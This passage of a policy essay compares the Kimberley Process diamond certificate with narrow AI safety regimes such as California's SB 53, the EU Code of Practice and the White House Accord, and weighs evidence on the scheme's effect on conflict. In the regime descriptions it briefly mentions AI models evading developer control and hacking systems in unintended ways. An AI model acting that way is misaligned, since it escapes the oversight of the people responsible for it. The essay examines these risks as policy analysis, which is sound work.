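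Defenders also worry that governments would leave a scheme that judged them. Bin Sulayem calls slow consensus "the price of a sovereign buy-in". If a large producer left, other participants would have to choose between losing its diamonds and giving up the rule that they trade only with each other. The World Diamond Council seems to have moved towards this view. Mining Weekly's *If stronger scope is not agreed at KP meeting, reform has 'failed'* records that in 2019 the council wanted the definition of conflict diamonds to include severe violence by state security forces. In 2025, after talks broke down over state violence, Zerouki said that state actions lay outside the scheme's authority.

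A narrow scope does not guarantee unity either. In January 2026 the African Diamond Council threatened to create a rival certificate unless India, the incoming chair, made fundamental reforms, according to Rough & Polished's *African Diamond Council threatens alternative certification system* (2026).

### The certificate as a legal floor

The defenders' most important argument accepts that other abuses matter but leaves them to others. Bin Sulayem describes the scheme as a "state-level floor of assurance", which national law enforces, and due diligence as an "overlay" that deals with wider risks such as labour conditions. On this view the two complement each other, and critics who want to replace one with the other are offering a false choice.

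The Kimberley Process does set a minimum standard, at least in law. Ezeudu argues in *From a Soft Law Process to Hard Law Obligations* that the scheme places hard obligations on participants in practice, although lawyers classify it as soft law. It also reaches traders who have no brand to protect and would ignore a voluntary code. According to the JCK commentary on Marange, it would be hard to build another mechanism with as much reach.

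Asscher told the UN meeting that the industry had built three layers on top of the Kimberley Process: the World Diamond Council's System of Warranties, the Responsible Jewellery Council's Code of Practices, and individual companies' due diligence. The System of Warranties is the broadest, since it applies to rough diamonds, polished diamonds and diamond jewellery each time one business sells to another.

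The original invoice warranty covered only conflict. In the newer version, the seller also "confirms adherence to the WDC SoW Guidelines", as the World Diamond Council's *Eight Words and a Set of Foundational Conventions That Expand the Scope* explains. The guidelines refer to international standards on human rights, labour, corruption and money laundering. Since 2021, companies using the new warranty have had to register online and complete an annual self-assessment, as Mining Weekly's *Diamond industry 'ready to reform' with launch of upgraded industry-applied mechanism* reports.

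Human Rights Watch had already examined the guidelines in 2020 and found them weak. The human rights and labour terms were "voluntary", and there was no procedure for monitoring, verification or complaints. Companies only had to "educate themselves on" the OECD's guidance, not follow it. The text published by AWDC, the Antwerp diamond trade's organisation, supports the first criticism, since buyers and sellers "must observe" the Kimberley rules but "voluntarily implement" the principles on rights and corruption. Industry representatives replied, in Mining Weekly's *WDC's revised system of warranties now requires self assessment*, that companies must fulfil every element that applies to their size and sector, which is hard to reconcile with the word "voluntarily".

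The yearly self-assessment, introduced after the Human Rights Watch report, does not provide an outside check. According to the World Diamond Council's *System of Warranties*, the council keeps only the data it needs to register companies and tailor the questionnaire. Each company gets a PDF of its answers, which it may show to business partners. The council also acknowledges that the system is not in itself a business standard, because a standard has measurable benchmarks that someone can audit. Bin Sulayem says that sellers who fail to comply face expulsion from diamond exchanges and legal action. Those penalties are plausible for falsely stating that stones are conflict free, but much less so for breaking a voluntary principle when nobody checks compliance.

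Any independent checking therefore has to come from the other two layers. The Responsible Jewellery Council uses auditors, and the World Diamond Council's online tool automatically accepts companies that comply with the jewellery council's code. But in May 2020 about 30 percent of the jewellery council's 1,256 members had not yet been through certification, and it did not require companies to publish audit reports. As for companies' own efforts, Human Rights Watch found that 11 of the 15 jewellers it assessed had improved their due diligence since 2018, yet few could trace any diamonds to the mine. Enforcement in both layers is patchy, and a little-known trader may face very little of it.

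Even strong additional standards would not be enough if companies skipped them because they already had the basic certificate. Human Rights Watch found a similar problem with one such standard: some jewellers treated membership of the Responsible Jewellery Council as a guarantee of responsible sourcing and did not assess the risks themselves. Global Witness has warned the industry against "hiding behind the KP", in Mining Weekly's *Global Witness says more needs to be done*. The World Diamond Council answered that it was pursuing its own reforms while it waited for governments. Peter Karakchiev of the World Jewellery Confederation said much the same about the new warranties, explaining that the industry had hoped the Kimberley Process would add human rights and labour rights, and put them into its own system when it didn't. If so, the gap in the certificate encouraged companies to do more,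 at least on paper.

The floor argument therefore depends on whether a narrow certificate leads companies and governments to do more or less about the harms it leaves out. Anyone who proposes a certificate against one AI misuse and expects other rules to deal with the rest needs an answer to the same question.

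## AI safety checks limited to a few misuses

In early December 2026, nobody outside the developers was publicly certifying that an AI model met a fixed standard against one named misuse, as a government does when it certifies that a parcel of diamonds has not financed rebels. But governments and companies were running or promising checks that partly resembled such certification. Most applied to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They usually covered a short list of harms, and nearly all the lists included biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

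| Regime | Who checks | Harms in scope | Examples outside the scope | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate proposals by Mitt Romney and colleagues, 2024 (never enacted) | A federal body | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats | Fraud, deepfakes, discrimination | Nothing, since Congress did not pass them |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Commerce Department) | Government testers, by agreement with developers | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | Discrimination, users' mental health, labour harms | Reports on some models |
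| White House order of June 2026 | National Security Agency, with other agencies | Advanced cyber capabilities | Everything else, including biological weapons | No results; the benchmark is classified |
| California's SB 53 | The developer; the state can seek fines | Catastrophes involving weapons, crimes a model commits unsupervised, or loss of control | Harms below a high threshold of deaths or damage | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
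| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer; a state office oversees it | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | The developer's safety framework |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office supervises | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other large-scale risks the developer identifies | Harms to individuals that do not add up to a large-scale risk | Summaries, where publishing them helps to manage the risk |
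| Developers' own frameworks | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Usually weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Most everyday harms, which companies handle under other policies | The framework and reports on new models |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | "Areas like" cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking by models | No other harm is named | No duty to publish the auditor's findings |
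| AIUC-1 (private certificate) | An outside auditor, with repeated technical tests | Security, privacy, safety, reliability and other risks of AI agents | Frontier models as such; effects on jobs | The standard, and who holds the certificate |

### A test for cyberattacks alone

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the narrowest scope in the table. It directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.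 The aim is presumably to let banks, hospitals and utilities repair their software before attackers get an equally good tool.

The designation is almost the reverse of a certificate, because it marks a model as powerful enough to worry about, and a model below the threshold gets no public statement that it is safe. A buyer also could not look up the standard. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. A developer may therefore release a model with strong hacking skills without showing it to any official.

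The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The center has tested for other things when officials cared about them. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek also measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. The center publishes such findings but does not award models a pass.

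### Laws written around catastrophe

Romney's proposals would have come closer to a certificate. In April 2024 he and fellow senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and a bill followed that December. Developers of the largest models would have had to satisfy a federal body about those threats before release, and that body could have blocked any model that fell short.

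California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". To meet the definition, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and the model must contribute in at least one of three ways. It may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

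Theft by deception is on that list, but anyone who reads only the list will overestimate what such a law covers, because most of the exclusions come from the threshold. If criminals used a model to cheat two million people out of $1,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion. The law would probably still not count them as a catastrophe, because they would come from two million separate frauds directed by people. It would probably also not count the harm from a chatbot that worsened many users' depression, one user at a time.

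SB 53 also excludes information that the public can find in much the same form elsewhere, which is a legal version of the uplift test. It doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator, though they must describe how they use one. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk. That gives a published framework more legal weight than the diamond trade's annual self-assessment, though companies write both. New York's RAISE Act, as amended after the governor signed it in December 2025, largely follows SB 53.

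The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the widest scope of the official regimes. It names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale ("systemic") risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Discrimination could qualify if it were widespread enough. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the code helps companies meet duties under the EU's AI Act that apply whether or not they sign. Developers send a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, which supervises them but does not certify the model.

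Two House texts from mid-2026 also focus on catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft, defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) contains the same kind of balancing test. Under such a test, a very useful model could pass with more remaining danger than a less useful one, so a pass would not mean that the model met a fixed limit on any misuse. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Josh Hawley, would set up an evaluation programme under the Secretary of Energy. Its opening statement lists a much wider range of concerns, including civil liberties and healthy labour markets as well as national security.

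### Company frameworks and private certificates

Developers wrote their own lists before these laws required them to. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also covers harmful manipulation. These documents can affect how a model is released. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic had written the standard, run or commissioned the tests and made the decision itself, so the result was not a misuse certificate.

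Private firms sell certificates with outside auditors. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), is a full certificate, but it covers a broad range of risks, from data leaks to unreliable answers. Its typical reader is a business buying a customer service agent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that AIUC-1 includes quarterly retesting and that its sponsors recently paired it with SOC 2, a common examination of companies' data controls.

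The closest thing to a legally required single-harm AI audit is a check for discrimination in hiring. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish poor results and keep using the tool. Researchers led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have been using a tool that the law covers, but the researchers could not tell because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

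### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

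The accord sets out four layers of control, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

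*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that came in a White House statement in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

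Neither the accord nor the December timetable specifies what the auditors must examine. Under the accord, they must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. The words "areas like" leave the list of harms open, so one auditor might look at fraud while another checks only the three named threats. Companies must also hire the auditor a month before they need to have any minimum standards. An auditor could honestly report that every control works as designed even if the design is poor. Similarly, when officials in Antwerp confirm that a parcel matches its certificate, they learn little about the mine.

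The EU code goes furthest towards filling this gap because it ties evaluation to named risks and, with some exceptions, calls for independent outside evaluators. Developers still have much freedom to choose the tests and decide how much risk to accept.

Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. She also warns that if major risks fall outside an audit's scope, "customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement". Her firm sells the kind of accredited assurance she recommends. Another auditor asks for similar rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that they would also protect careful auditors from being undercut. Both auditors clearly have a commercial interest, but Desai's warning is sound because nothing in the accord guards against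 customers reading too much into an audit.

On the day of the signing, Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, requested unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill for mandatory safety reviews. Republican Senator Ted Cruz objected, which blocked the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection defeats such a request, so this doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill. An earlier Warner bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), was meant instead to improve how officials track AI security and safety incidents.

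### The case for a short list

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains one of the clearest arguments for a narrow scope. To qualify for its strictest treatment, a risk must be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means the danger did not exist without the AI system. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen could meet all five conditions. Biased hiring fails at least two, because employers discriminated long before AI and a court can order some remedy.

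The argument is strongest on measurement. A tester can measure whether novices with a model get further in a laboratory task than novices without one. Fraud is much harder to test this way. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The text may be identical to an honest marketing email, and a model asked to write it lacks the information to distinguish the two. They conclude that defences against such misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email filters. If they are right, a certificate that a model "does not help with fraud" would be close to meaningless. But their argument also applies to many cyber tasks, since defenders and attackers can use the same tool to find weaknesses, and cyberattacks are on nearly every official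 list.

Romney and his colleagues acknowledged that AI poses a range of risks, but thought Congress should prioritize threats to national security that could kill on a large scale. Governments also have an advantage in assessing these threats because they hold classified knowledge about weapons that a company or university cannot easily get, but they know no more than anyone else about whether chatbots make teenagers lonely.

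Others want few rules of any kind. The June 2026 order praises the administration for refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. People who hold this view like a short list because it limits what the government may demand. Their view differs from the belief that the named misuses are uniquely dangerous, which could justify very strict rules, as it did for Romney.

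### The harms it leaves out

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, argued the opposite in London in November 2023, on the opening day of a nearby intergovernmental summit on AI safety. She described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. She concluded that AI safety must address the "full spectrum" of risk, including threats to individuals and communities as well as humanity.

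In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development over future dangers. They wrote that AI's harms were already "real and present", and listed the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. None of these appears on the short lists in American law. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that July that technical work on models cannot make AI safe on its own, because harm also depends on the institutions and people around them.

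California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a related argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He said that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". His worry was about which models the bill covered, but he also complained that it took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models. (Evidence on whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from nearer harms comes later.)

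The two sides are partly answering different questions. OpenAI's five conditions are a reasonable way to decide which dangers need the strictest tests before a model's release, but they are poorly suited to deciding which harms the law should address, since they would exclude most crimes. A critic can therefore accept a narrow certificate and still object strongly if it is the only rule.

### What other laws already cover

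Other rules exist, but their coverage is uneven. Fraud is the easiest case because ordinary criminal law applies whatever tool the criminal uses. The June 2026 order itself directs the attorney general to prioritise the statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. A more specific measure, the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, was still pending in February, when the law firm Steptoe last updated its *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

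The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Discrimination in hiring, housing and lending was illegal before AI, and an employer cannot escape liability by blaming software. But discrimination by an AI tool is hard to prove because rejected applicants rarely know how the tool scored them.

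Protection for users' mental health is newer and more limited. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured users sue. It covers chatbots designed to meet social needs, so people may dispute whether it applies to a general assistant that someone treats as a friend. In the United States, protection against labour harms is weakest. In the EU, a directive that member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026 limits how digital platforms may use algorithms to manage their workers, but it offers little to people outside Europe who label data for AI companies.

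Surveillance is the misuse that most resembles the diamond case. The EU's AI Act bans some practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and Illinois lets people sue companies that take their biometric data without consent. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Governments wrote these exceptions for themselves, just as the Kimberley definition leaves out violence by a state's own soldiers. Ordinary laws may not protect citizens whose own government misuses AI. In Marange, the state that should have enforced such laws was committing the abuses.

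Several of the American protections are state laws, and Congress could remove them. A Senate draft of September 2026 would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Negotiations had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). If a later bill combined a broad override with a short list of catastrophic harms, people harmed in other ways would lose protection they now have. The Kimberley Process never crowded out other protections by statute in this way, since no government had to repeal a labour law to join it.

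## Whether the scheme reduced the harm it names

Supporters of a single-harm certificate can't justify leaving out other harms if it does little about the one it covers. For the Kimberley Process, the test is whether rebels fought less because diamonds became harder to sell. The most detailed attempt to measure this is *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024), which compared parts of Africa where diamonds are easy to dig with the rest of the continent, before and after the scheme began. The paper concluded that the scheme cut the frequency of armed conflict in diamond areas by more than half.

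### Fighting where diamonds are easy to dig

The researchers divided Africa into squares of half a degree, about 55 kilometres on each side at the equator, and kept 10,128 of them. They then identified which squares had *alluvial diamonds*, which rivers carry away from their original rock and people can dig with simple tools. They used geology rather than a map of working mines, because fighting can itself open or close a mine. A square counts as a diamond square if it contains a stretch of river up to 600 kilometres downstream from rock of the right type and age to hold diamonds. This gave 689 diamond squares. Some of these probably have no diggers, so the researchers regard their estimate as a lower bound.

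Binzel and colleagues recorded whether at least one battle took place in each square in each year from 1997 to 2013. They used data from ACLED, a project that logs violent events and defines a battle as violence between two organised armed groups. ACLED counts attacks on civilians separately, and they left those out, so their measure would not count the army's shooting of unarmed diggers at Marange in 2008. This exclusion suits a test of the scheme's stated purpose, but the results don't show whether diamond areas became safer for the people working in them.

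In an average year from 1997 to 2000, 8.6 percent of diamond squares saw a battle, against 3.6 percent of the others, a gap of 5 percentage points. From 2002 to 2005 the figures were 3.8 and 3.1 percent, a gap of 0.7 points. Economists call this comparison of gaps *difference-in-differences*. It removes anything that made Africa as a whole more or less peaceful, since that would move both groups of squares together. The full version is a regression:

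Y(i,t) = α + Σ β(k) × D(i) × P(k) + φ(t) + δ(i) + ε(i,t)

Here Y is 1 if square i had a battle in year t, D is 1 for a diamond square, and P marks one of four periods. The terms φ and δ give every year and every square its own baseline, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Each β measures how much the gap in that period differed from the gap in 2001. The scheme officially began in January 2003, but the researchers treat 2002 as its first year because participants at a March 2002 meeting asked countries that could already issue certificates to start at once.

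The estimated fall for 2002–2005 is 5.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the plausible range is about 2 to 9 points. The table shows this result and the main checks, all as falls in percentage points. The last column, recalculated from the published estimates, measures the fall from the 1997–2000 average instead of from 2001 alone.

| Comparison | 2002–2005 | 2006–2009 | 2010–2013 | 2002–2005, measured from 1997–2000 |
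|---|---|---|---|---|
| All squares | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Without Angola and Sierra Leone | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Without squares suited to hard-rock diamond mines | 4.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Allowing for weather and geography | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Also comparing only within the same country and year | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Different conflict data (UCDP) | 5.1 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 3.4 |

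The third row deals with other reforms from the same years, such as American enforcement of anti-bribery law, which targeted large industrial mines. The last row uses a dataset that leaves out conflicts with fewer than 25 combat deaths in a year. Neither changes the overall result much.

Binzel and colleagues also ran a placebo test on gold. Gold diggers often work river gravels with similar tools, but the scheme does not cover gold. If something had reduced fighting around small-scale mining in general, fighting should also have fallen in the 4,405 squares suited to alluvial gold, but it didn't. Fighting there didn't rise noticeably either, as it might have if many armed groups had moved from diamonds to gold, though the data stop in 2013, the year the Central African embargo began.

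### The wars that ended in 2002 and 2003

Sierra Leone's war ended in January 2002, and Angola's ended that spring after government troops killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi. Rebels in both countries had held diamond fields, so peace would have narrowed the gap between diamond squares and others even without the Kimberley Process.

When Binzel and colleagues exclude the two countries, about half of the early effect disappears. The remaining effect is statistically fragile. The paper describes it as significant at the 10 percent level in the text but at the 5 percent level in the main table, and it is not significant at either level under one alternative method of calculating the standard errors.

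The choice of 2001 as the base year also matters more here. Outside Angola and Sierra Leone, the gap in 2001 was 2.4 points wider than in 1997 or 1998. It was roughly back to its 1997–1998 level in 2002 and 2003, and was clearly smaller only from 2004. The scheme may have needed two years to take effect, or the gap may have narrowed because the wars in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Liberia ended in 2003, since both countries are still in the smaller sample.

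Comparing squares only with others in the same country and year is a better answer to the rival explanation. This removes any effect a peace agreement has equally across a country, and the estimated fall is still 4.5 points. But where rebels had based themselves in the diamond fields, the end of the war would calm those fields most, and the comparison would not remove that extra effect.

The same check casts some doubt on whether the effect was permanent. Within countries, the effect shrinks over time from 4.5 to 2.9 percentage points, while the main estimate grows. Part of that growth reflects more fighting in squares without diamonds, where the share with a battle rose from 3.1 percent in 2002–2005 to 5.1 percent in 2010–2013. In diamond squares, the share rose from 3.8 to 4.1 percent.

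Diamond controls may also have helped to end the wars, in which case dropping Angola and Sierra Leone leaves out part of the real effect. In its report to the UN General Assembly, the Kimberley Process (2006) called the scheme "both a major contributor and a beneficiary" of the improved security. It is easier to show that the scheme benefited from the improved security than that it contributed to it. Any pressure that diamond controls put on UNITA before Savimbi's death came from the UN sanctions of 1998, which already required certificates for Angolan stones.

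According to Binzel and colleagues, an earlier country-level study from 2016 linked the scheme to less conflict, while a 2017 paper on mining and conflict found no substantial effect. Their own study appeared as a discussion paper in 2023, and EconPapers' *Details about Dietmar Fehr*, a publication list updated in August 2025, includes no journal version. The scheme probably reduced fighting in diamond areas, but "more than half" is best treated as an upper estimate.

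Trade figures show more directly how the scheme might work. Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, found that two countries trade more rough diamonds with each other when both are members, whether they are small traders or big hubs. They also found that a civil war cuts a country's diamond exports more sharply under the scheme than without it. The designers wanted this effect, since membership brings market access and war puts that access at risk. But customs records cover only declared trade. If a rebel's diamonds leave under a neighbouring country's name, the statistics show a fall in exports from the country at war even though the rebel still gets paid.

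### From 15 percent to under 1 percent

Defenders more often cite a simpler figure, the fall in conflict diamonds from 4–15 percent of the market to under 1 percent. The 4 and 15 percent figures come from different years, so they are not a range of uncertainty.

The 4 percent figure is rounded up from De Beers' estimate of 3.7 percent for 1999. IDEX Online's *PAC Estimates Conflict Diamonds at 0.1%-0.2% of Trade* (2006) gives Partnership Africa Canada's reconstruction of the calculation: $150 million from Angola, $70 million from Sierra Leone and $35 million from Congo, out of world production worth $6.8 billion. The higher figure refers to 1996 and 1997, when UNITA held far more of Angola's diamond fields and was exporting as much as $700 million a year. Including Sierra Leone and Congo, Partnership Africa Canada estimated the share at 12–14 percent, while Global Witness' *The Truth About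 Diamonds* (2006) put it at "as much as 15%".

If both figures are roughly right, most of the fall from 15 percent had happened by 1999, before the first meeting in Kimberley. The share then kept falling. Cook (2003), in *Diamonds and Conflict*, a report for the US Congress, quotes a De Beers director who put it at less than 2 percent in April 2002, nine months before the scheme officially launched. De Beers had an interest in a low number, but Cook thought a decline plausible and suggested that the end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone might explain it. Global Witness, which was campaigning for tighter controls at the time, also credited peace agreements.

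The figure of under 1 percent was in use by December 2006, when President Festus Mogae of Botswana, which then chaired the scheme, presented its report at the United Nations. In UN News' *General Assembly backs Kimberley Process to prevent diamonds from funding conflict*, he contrasts it with "possibly about 4 per cent" before certification. That month, Partnership Africa Canada calculated a share of 0.1–0.2 percent on a strict count, which included only Côte d'Ivoire, the one country with officially recognised conflict diamonds. UN investigators valued Ivorian diamond output at $9–23 million a year, and world production in 2005 was worth $12.67 billion. Part of the drop since 1999 comes from growth in the value of world production. The $255 million of conflict diamonds counted for 1999 would have been only 2 percent of the 2005 total.

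This count excludes stones tainted by state or gang violence. It also excludes smuggled diamonds in general, which Global Witness thought might make up as much as 20 percent of world trade. More surprisingly, it excludes some diamonds that seem to fit the scheme's own definition. The three-year review attached to the 2006 report mentions rebel factions and militias extracting and trading diamonds in Congo, and a U.S. State Department fact sheet lists Côte d'Ivoire and parts of Congo as places where diamonds still financed conflict. Neither document gives a value for those stones, and they count as zero in the official percentage.

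The Kimberley Process website has since stated that 99.8 percent of diamonds come from conflict-free sources, which matches the upper end of the 2006 estimate. In Mining Weekly's *Bloody diamonds entering the market now only 0.2% of global supply*, the president of a federation of diamond exchanges cites the same figure in calling the scheme "totally successful". Participants lifted the embargo on the Central African Republic in November 2024, so a strict count would now give 100 percent regardless of what armed groups there are doing.

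The figures from before the scheme are no more reliable. *Revealing the dark side of the moon*, by the World Diamond Council, which represents the trade, describes the volumes and values of diamonds mined and sold in that period as "essentially conjecture". Without a known total, nobody can calculate a reliable percentage. Rebels appear to have earned far less from diamonds in 2006 than in 1996, but the percentages don't show how much of that fall the scheme caused.

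### Weak checks or a narrow scope

Some critics think weak checking is the scheme's main fault. *A Reminder on Valentine's Day That Diamond Might Not Be Conflict Free* (Cuadros, 2025) lists lax monitoring, almost no enforcement and a narrow definition as separate problems, and the first two would remain even if participants widened the definition. *International Trade* (GAO, 2002), a report by US government auditors published while the scheme was still a proposal, had already warned that some high-risk activities would face only "recommended" controls, and that the industry would police itself once stones had reached their first foreign port.

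Côte d'Ivoire was the clearest test, because nobody disputed that rebels held its northern mines, and the government had never issued a Kimberley certificate. Even so, UN experts concluded in 2006 that Ivorian stones were reaching the legal trade through Mali, a non-member of the scheme, and Ghana, a member. According to Global Witness, Ghana was certifying them as conflict-free. The scheme's technical experts tried to build a "footprint" of Ivorian diamonds from the mix of sizes in a typical batch, but this works only on unsorted stones, and smugglers sorted theirs first. From 2003 to 2006, the EU seized $1.5 million of rough diamonds from all sources, much less than the low estimate of one year's Ivorian production.

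Smugglers also got diamonds past the embargo on the Central African Republic. International Relations Review's *The Central African Republic* (2025) estimates that 140,000 carats were smuggled into Congo in the year after the 2013 suspension. The estimate is rough, but that amount would have been hard to spot in export statistics, since Congo reported an average of about 25 million carats a year between 2004 and 2013 and the smuggled stones would have added little more than half a percent. Other stones went through Cameroon, and Verité's *Trafficking Risk in Sub-Saharan African Supply Chains* reports that some left with certificates falsely naming Cameroon as their origin. Those should have been easier to spot in the statistics, because Cameroon's declared production averaged under 2,000 carats a year.

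Governments largely vouch for their own compliance, since the scheme has no permanent staff or budget. The 2006 review acknowledged that review visits could miss even "total non-compliance" because the teams had no time for deep research. Venezuela seems to have been such a case. Partnership Africa Canada's *Other Facets* (2006) reported that the country had officially exported no diamonds since January 2005, although it produced around 150,000 carats a year. All of them were leaving illegally, and Venezuela was still a participant. The review also recommended sharing documents from these visits more systematically with all participants, observers and selected international bodies, but it did not propose giving the public the same access.

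If this is how participants check for rebel finance, adding forced labour and police violence to the certificate would only add promises they could not keep. A Ghanaian official who could not tell where a parcel was dug could not tell whether a child had dug it. IMPACT's priority was similar, since it left mainly because governments could not trace stones. There is also a practical argument for starting with the checks, because participants have sometimes agreed to tighten them, while the definition of conflict diamonds has proved much harder to change. In November 2006 they gave Ghana three months to repair its controls, and Partnership Africa Canada reported in *Killing Kimberley Conflict Diamonds and Paper Tigers* that no diamonds could leave in the meantime without expert outside oversight. The group admitted that much of its earlier pessimism had been "misplaced".

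Those who consider the scheme's narrow scope its main flaw can reply that even perfect checking would not have been enough at Marange, where no rebels were involved and no rule barred exports until forced labour ended.

Binzel and colleagues' results complicate the argument for putting checks first, because if the scheme reduced fighting at all, it did so with the poor controls that critics describe. They cite Nina Engwicht's research on Sierra Leone to explain how this could happen. Strict enforcement may matter less than whether governments can keep rebels from profiting from the legal market, by formal or informal means. If most producing countries succeed, rebels have to sell through fewer and riskier channels, even though some stones still get through.

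That explanation depends on governments wanting the certificate to work. A government facing a rebellion wants to cut off the rebels' income, so it may certify diamonds tolerably well even without close oversight. It has less incentive to expose abuses by its own soldiers or the guards at a state-owned mine. Self-certification that was good enough against rebels would therefore probably fail against state violence. If participants widened the scheme to cover that violence, they would also need inspectors independent of the government being inspected.

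## Whether action on one harm weakens action on others

Showing whether the Kimberley Process crowded out action on forced labour or child labour requires comparing what happened after 2003 with what would have happened without the scheme, rather than just counting what happened. Suppose newspapers ran 10 stories a year about child labour in diamond mines before 2003 and 15 a year afterwards. The scheme crowded out half the coverage if newspapers would otherwise have run 30 stories a year, even though coverage rose, but it tripled coverage if they would have run only five.

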